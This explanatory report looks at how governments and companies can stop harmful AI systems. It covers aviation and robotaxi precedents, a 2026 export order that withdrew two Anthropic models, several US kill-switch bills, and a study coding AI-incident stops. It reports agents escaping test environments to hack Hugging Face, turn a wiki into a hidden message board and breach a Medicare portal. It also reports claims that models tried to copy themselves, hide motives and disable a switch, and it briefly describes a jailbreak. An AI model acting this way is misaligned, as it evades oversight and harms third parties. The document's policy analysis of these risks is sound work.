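If a company will not stop a dangerous system, a government may be able to order it to do so. Regulators have long issued such orders for aircraft and, more recently, for driverless cars. In June 2026 the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models, and over the following months members of Congress proposed several powers specific to AI. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

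### Grounded aircraft and suspended robotaxis

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the type a day after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first saw no basis to follow, but grounded the planes on March 13, three days after the crash, when new evidence suggested that the two accidents were similar.

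The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, and the FAA published its conditions for ending it. Airlines had to install corrected flight-control software, reroute some wiring, retrain their pilots and test-fly each aircraft. Boeing knew what it had to fix. Foreign regulators could judge the fix for themselves, and several kept the aircraft grounded for longer than the FAA did.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, never resumed service after California suspended it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over should have been a safe way to end a trip after a collision, but the car's software had failed to recognise that she was underneath.

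The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The three-week delay shows how much a regulator depends on what the company tells it. The department told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

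A stop order can also be much narrower. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued service on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

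An airliner needs a certificate and a driverless car needs a permit, so regulators could suspend those approvals. American law requires no permit to release an AI model, so when the government wanted to stop one in 2026, it had to use a legal power from another field.

### The order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it had disabled both models for everyone by midnight.

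The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, such letters avoid the public consultation that a new rule normally requires, and officials had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Officials had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

It is unclear whether the law authorizes such an order. When someone in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, she receives only text, and the model's weights stay in Virginia. A Harvard Law Review essay calls it unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Anthropic obeyed the order and its models were available again within three weeks, so no court has ruled on the question.

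The government feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had received only a spoken account of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When the company reviewed a demonstration, it found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that if everyone had to withdraw models over findings like this, nearly all new releases by the leading developers would stop.

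This is a strong argument if Anthropic described the technique accurately, because removing one model protects nobody if competing models can do the same thing. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it conceded in the same statement that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. Outsiders could not weigh the two accounts because the government had not published its evidence.

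In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and the remaining users regained access the next day.

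Anthropic also promised to give the government its most capable models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. A shared scale would be useful, since much of the June dispute was about severity. But the company and the department negotiated the terms of the restart in private, so other AI developers could learn little about how to avoid a similar letter. The FAA, by contrast, published its conditions, so every airline and foreign regulator could see what had changed.

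The order took both models offline within seven hours, but it was too broad. Officials wanted to keep a capability away from hostile foreigners, and they also took it away from American hospitals and allied governments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

### An attack that its target stopped

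A month later, OpenAI's agents left an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. This case got more of Congress's attention than any other. Hugging Face needed no special authority to stop the agents, because a company may block anyone from its own servers.

Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. During that time, a government with full power to shut down any AI system would have had trouble using that power, because nobody outside OpenAI could have told officials whose models were responsible.

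### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23. It combines a design requirement with a public power to stop AI systems. Critics called it a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack (Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). But the sponsor's copy of the bill (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the attack may have influenced the bill's timing more than its contents.

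The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would require each such company to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. stop the system from producing output
2. end users' access to it
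3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down.

The third item is the most useful for everyday problems because it lets a company cut off one attacker without disconnecting other users. If the Commerce Department had been able to specify a pattern of use in June, Anthropic might have blocked the suspicious requests and kept both models running.

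*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also describes a requirement to be able to slow a system down, but the bill itself only requires Homeland Security to consider mandating intermediate steps. These include limiting a system's speed, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. The backup is the closest the bill comes to a safe state, and it would be better as a firm requirement for any system that a hospital or power company relies on.

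An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, which may include any of the four stops.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and operating records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
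4. Homeland Security checks this by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The third is the system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and the fourth is the system pursuing a goal that nobody intended, for example by altering its own safety restrictions. The last two require no harm, which is valuable because an order that had to wait for ten deaths would come much too late.

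But the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, however serious the risk beforehand. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary may be slow to hear of it. That deadline may be reasonable for a careful written account, but the Secretary needs a phone call on the first day to use an emergency power in time.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. A company that received a mistaken order could therefore be offline for a week without getting an answer. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

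No rule says when an order ends or what the company must do to restart, which is surprising because the aviation and robotaxi regulators covered this at length. After a fault in a model that businesses use every day, the company would at least need to know what evidence would satisfy Homeland Security.

The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it would obey. One that earned $20 billion would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep more than half. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

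### Would the bill have covered June and July?

It is doubtful that Lieu's bill covers the Hugging Face breach, though his office presents it as an answer to both of the summer's incidents. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and red-teaming means simulated attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the activity stopped being a test when the agents reached another company's servers. That reading is sensible, but the sponsors could easily write it into the bill.

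The June case fits no better, because a jailbreak involves a person deliberately using a model for something its developer forbids, and the bill is mostly about systems that go wrong by themselves. Homeland Security might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. But it would still need an incident outside testing, and Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

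The revenue test could exclude models in the first year after release, when people know least about their dangers. If the $500 million has to come from a single model, one released in March 2027 could not qualify until January 2028. If the test covers all of a company's AI products together, the largest developers would qualify immediately. Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update these definitions every year.

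### Other bills before Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch for it, and would let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

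Paul's question is a fair criticism of a broad mandate, but a size threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would address most of it. It would exclude a small prescription tool and place the duty for a large general-purpose model on its developer, not on the doctor using it.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, addresses the problem that many organisations don't know what agents are running on their networks. The bill would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on listing every agent, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while other organisations could choose whether to adopt them.

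This bill is the least dramatic of them and may well be the most useful for ordinary failures. Revoking an agent's access works even if the model resists, and verified identities would have shortened the search for whoever was attacking Hugging Face. Several of the bill's supporters, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security and would benefit from a federal standard that increased demand for it. That doesn't make the idea a bad one, but it is a reason to watch how NIST writes the standard.

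Three broader proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. The original bill, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, focused on audits and transparency and would have barred states from adding certain duties of their own. Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The government could refuse or withdraw that approval, as it can for aircraft. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

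| Proposal | Who decides to stop a system | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent is on | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, in the revised version | Introduced in July, since revised |
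| MONITOR Act | A new regulator, before release | Proposed in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

Lieu's bill has the best-placed sponsor, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. He wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, someone must reintroduce it in the next Congress. PolicyRisk lists supporters from both parties, though the House had not voted on it. In September, senators expected none of the AI bills then under discussion to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

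President Trump's opposition is a further obstacle, since Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. He favours the voluntary White House Accord. That position is hard to reconcile with his administration's action in June, when it sent a letter that took two models offline.

### Europe's existing power and Britain's proposal

The European Commission already has a power of the kind Congress is debating. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article's title uses the word "request", but since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine noncompliant providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

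The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. This process would have suited the June dispute, in which Anthropic eventually offered commitments, but it is too slow for an agent that is already attacking someone. Article 93 also gives officials no technical means of stopping a model, so they depend on the provider to stop it.

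Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The American bill has a similar gap. Both sets of legislators wanted to let companies test dangerous abilities safely, but neither text deals clearly with agents that escape during a test.

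On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", which his government will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is only a proposal and gives nobody the power to halt a system. It could still be valuable if it established whom a government should call when its hospitals are under attack from an agent running in another country.

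### Who should hold the switch

The case against leaving the switch with developers is that they lose money when they use it and may honestly believe their product is safe. In the June dispute, for example, Anthropic thought the government was mistaken and would not have withdrawn either model by choice, so both would have stayed online under Kennedy's bill. Keeping them online would have been right if the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic believed, but dangerous if it was not.

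In its statement objecting to the June order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that the process was set out in statute and was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious interest in better procedure, since it had just lost its best products to a secret letter. Even so, Anthropic disagrees with Lieu much less than Kennedy does.

The main fear about a government switch is that officials will use it for the wrong reasons. Bove recounts that earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing in the public record shows that this dispute caused the June order. But because the order was unexplained and the company was already at odds with the government, people may suspect that it did, and other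 developers may conclude that it is safer not to refuse the government anything.

Lieu's bill would reduce this danger by requiring an incident, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and a route to court. It would also exempt what companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This would protect security details attackers could use, but make it harder for the public to tell whether an order was justified.

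An industry source told Axios that foreign customers would be more reluctant to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about continuity for American businesses under Lieu's bill. Customers can partly protect themselves by keeping a second supplier or an older model ready. The June order left Anthropic's other models running, so presumably many customers had a fallback.

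Others doubt that any switch would work. Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion quickly. He also warned that companies might treat the legal minimum as a target and stop competing on safety.

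The objection about resistance is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers than for one that has been copied elsewhere, beyond the reach of an order to the developer. Anthropic, for example, withdrew two of the world's most capable models in an evening without needing their cooperation. The four capabilities in Lieu's bill would therefore work best before a system has spread, which is another reason to shorten the 15-day reporting period.

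An attacker might also try to forge a government order. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out each order itself, so Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. This limits the risk, because a hacker who broke into the department would still have to deceive the company's staff. The staff would need a quick way to confirm that an order was genuine, but the bill does not provide one.

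The two arrangements can be combined. Developers could remain free to stop a system at any time, with legal protection for honest mistakes, while the government kept the power to order a stop if they refused. To make that power harder to abuse, Congress could have each order expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it, and require the department to publish its conditions for a restart. An 18-day outage like the one in June would then have needed a judge's approval for its last four days.

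## A 2026 study of how harmful AI systems were actually stopped

Lawmakers have proposed giving users, manufacturers, companies and governments the ability to stop AI systems, without much evidence about who stops harmful ones now. Perez looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. In four out of five incidents, nothing stopped the system. That result is fairly solid for the incidents in the database, but the study's finding that legal authority was usually the missing element depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes.

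### How the study coded 1,400 incidents

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, at least half of them from 2024 or later. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Both read the same summary and up to eight news reports on each incident, and answered three questions:

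1. Was the AI system central to the harm? If it wasn't, the incident dropped out, which removed 187 and left 1,213.
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. Could somebody have stopped it? If no usable means existed, was the missing element a technology or a legal authority?

Where the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases personally and settled others by fixed rules. If no rule applied, the default was the answer less favourable to the paper's argument, for example that a stop had occurred. Perez lodged this procedure with a public registry before applying it to all the incidents, but after reviewing the models' disagreements in a preview of 200.

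Under the study's coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a shopping mall rolled over and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop. This rule is hard to apply consistently. The study does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, which came after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

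### Who did the stopping

The study found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency's order | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

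Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

Built-in cut-offs were the rarest kind, but the database probably undercounts them, because no newspaper reports it when a car brakes by itself and avoids a crash.

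Some of the stops came very late. An Australian court found the government's automated debt-collection system, known as robodebt, unlawful in 2019. The study counts this as a stop, although the system had already sent out hundreds of thousands of false debt notices. The database also contains little evidence about harmless systems that officials shut down in error, because such cases would seldom appear in a list of AI harms.

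Stops were more common when the system was more autonomous. They occurred in 18 percent of incidents with ordinary tools, 23 percent with systems that assist human decisions, and 32 percent with agentic systems, which here include robots and driverless cars as well as software agents. The pattern holds after allowing for the type of harm, although the models often differed in the level of autonomy they assigned to a system.

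Perez leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. A simpler explanation may be that driverless cars need permits. The pattern may therefore not hold for software agents, which don't need them.

### Missing laws, missing technology and deepfakes

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a usable means of stopping the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, no usable means existed, but one could have been provided. The study found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

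| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |
| Agentic systems that caused physical harm | 2 | 22 |

The overall figures support Perez's main argument that stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one. The pattern reverses for physical harm and agentic systems. The reversal is large, but it rests on few cases, and the registered plan did not include this breakdown.

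It is often unclear whether nobody had the authority to stop a system or somebody had it and didn't use it. The study's main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used it for years despite evidence that it was inaccurate and racially skewed. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to it in 2016 and let judges keep using it, with cautions, so the court may have had the authority to stop it.

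The two models coded this distinction differently in 273 of the 972 incidents. Typically, a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. These differences hardly affect the balance between legal and technical gaps, because legal gaps made up 83 percent of the cases that both models coded as lacking a usable stop.

A rule about deepfakes matters much more. The coding rules automatically classify the missing element as legal when people spread AI-generated fakes through online platforms, on the ground that victims mainly lack a takedown duty and a remedy that works across borders. That is reasonable, but the same rules include the premise that nobody can reliably screen out such fakes in advance, which is a technical gap.

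The deepfake rule appears in Claude's stated reasons for 331 of the 506 legal-gap cases, in Codex's for 322, and in both for 249. Excluding the 404 cases where it appears in at least one model's reasons leaves 102 legal gaps against 126 technical ones. Some of those 404 classifications may not have depended on the rule, so 102 is probably too low. An earlier version of the paper counted only 236 such cases, which would leave 270 legal gaps. For harms other than deepfakes and similar fakes, the balance therefore lies between two to one in favour of legal gaps and a slight majority of technical ones, which supports the argument much less strongly than four out of five.

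The judgement about whether a stop was feasible is also the least reliable of the three the models made. They agreed on it in about 60 percent of incidents. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a kappa of 0.32 here, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 41 percent of the time. The models' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.46. The coding rules worked less well on the full set than in their last trial, where kappa had reached 0.77.

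The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez chose 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, rechecked them and changed the coding of five. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with independent human coders, which would be the best check.

The finding that most incidents had no stop is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded the same way, 83 percent had none. If the disputed cases had been decided the other way, the overall figure would have risen from 80 to about 86 percent.

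### What the database misses

Careful coding cannot correct for incidents missing from the database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the same database when it held 962 incidents. They warn that it cannot show how common different AI harms are, because it relies on news reports, almost all in English, and a handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each.

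One of these people said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. If a company withdrew its system months later, news of the withdrawal might never have been added, and the models would have recorded no stop. The true share of stops could therefore be higher than 20 percent.

Richards and colleagues also found that companies seldom respond publicly. Just 48 incidents had any report tagged as a response, and only 3 percent of those reports were official statements by the developer or the organisation using the system. The strongest demands for legislation followed incidents, mostly deepfakes, in which nobody knew who had made or used the AI. This fits Perez's view that victims of deepfakes lack a legal remedy. But a right against the developer would not help a victim who cannot identify the developer, so the duty has to fall on the platform.

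*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined how organisations come to abandon harmful algorithms. Some did so within hours of discovering the harm, while other systems did damage for years. Takaful, which allocates cash payments to people in Jordan, was still in use when the paper was published. Some systems that an incident database lists as not stopped may therefore be stopped later.

The database is also a poor guide to AI agents. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, and two-thirds of those concerned physical harm. Perez found two cases of a system resisting a stop, but neither is a clear case of a machine trying to avoid shutdown. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting political claims into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

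The study's data end before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a hidden message board and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal. The same study done a year later might find many more cases involving agents and a different pattern in how systems were stopped.

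### Four questions about forty laws and policies

For any rule about stopping AI, Perez asks what the available controls can stop, who may use them, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

California's failed PAUSE Act was unusually clear on all four questions. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the company would have had to keep the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The control would have stopped one conversation, the company would have operated it, and the second expression of crisis would have triggered it. The knowledge that counted would have been that of a moderator who worked for the company. Perez objects to this reliance on the company's own moderator because it kept the whole decision inside the firm.

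Seven of the forty instruments in the survey have a binding stop provision. Of those, only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and the older of Korea's two laws apply to a running system. The others mostly suspend a service or somebody's use of it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output, but other customers can keep using the system. None of the seven specifies the order in which to shut down an agent's parts.

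Seven out of forty is less bad than it sounds, because at least eleven of the forty are voluntary principles, standards or company policies, which could not contain a binding provision. Another thirteen are state laws on companion chatbots that Perez counts separately.

The survey covers only instruments written mainly to govern AI, so it leaves out vehicle codes, the aviation law used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and the data-protection law that Italy used against ChatGPT. Yet the incident study counts the 737 MAX grounding and the suspension of Pony.ai's permit among its agency stops. The survey therefore shows that AI laws seldom contain a power to stop a system, but it doesn't show how often governments have that power under other laws.

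### A remedy with several switches

Since no single halt stops a whole agent, Perez proposes four main changes:

1. Each company that controls part of an agent would have to maintain a way to halt that part and use it when ordered. The companies would agree on a binding plan before the agent went into service.
2. In an emergency, a government agency could order infrastructure companies, such as those that supply computing power or host models, to interrupt a particular agent. The harm would have to be serious and imminent.
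3. Organisations that use AI could see the provider's test records. Independent evaluators could inspect models, dispute the developer's findings and require the regulator to answer them.
4. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service during an AI shutdown. People could also keep copies of their medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

The case for binding plans draws on the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because anyone it tried to force would have quit. A company that hosts a profitable agent might be even less cooperative.

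An emergency order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could seek prompt review.

Expiry matters because court review may not be enough. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew it and issued another that also halted drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

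Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 with up to five approved verification organisations, which will have no power over companies that decline to take part. Perez instead wants enforceable rights of access to evidence.

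The incident data give little support to the emergency power over infrastructure. Platforms and cloud providers stopped 34 systems without it, and the database contains hardly any of the fast-moving disasters it is meant for. The proposal is based mainly on the July attack and on theory. Perez argues that a capable system might hide its failures, so a lack of recorded incidents should not reassure anyone. That is a fair point, but it also means the database cannot show how urgently governments need the power.

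### What the numbers mean for each kind of rule

The number of private-law cases may understate the role of personal rights. Only 13 of the 41 court stops rested on private law, such as contract or tort. One of them was a 2020 Italian ruling that the delivery company Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. But individuals can also bring public-law cases, as Deanna Amato did against the Australian government in the case that led to the robodebt ruling. The results also don't show how many companies withdrew a system because somebody complained.

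A personal right could help most with deepfakes. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, lets people shown in intimate images without their consent ask a platform to remove them. The platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Removal doesn't stop the software that made the image, but it stops the image from spreading, which is probably what the victim needs most urgently.

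The case for design requirements is strongest for vehicles and robots, since technology was missing in 51 of the 64 physical-harm cases where no usable stop existed. However, a rule requiring only a stop button would not necessarily have filled that gap. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a truck crossing its path, and the driver died. The driver already had a brake. The study treats the missing technology as the ability to detect the hazard in time, which a button would not have provided.

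The study gives more support to organisational duties. Companies stopped more systems than anyone else, and in 340 incidents somebody had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. The coding procedure inflates that figure because it put many disputed cases in this group. But a typical disputed case involved a company that could have switched off its system and had no duty to do so, which an organisational duty would change.

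The 506 legal gaps are Perez's main evidence for wider public powers. Even if they are classified correctly, they show only that nobody had clear authority to require a stop. An agency with a new power would still have to notice the harm and decide to act, and the 340 unused stops give reason to doubt that it always would.
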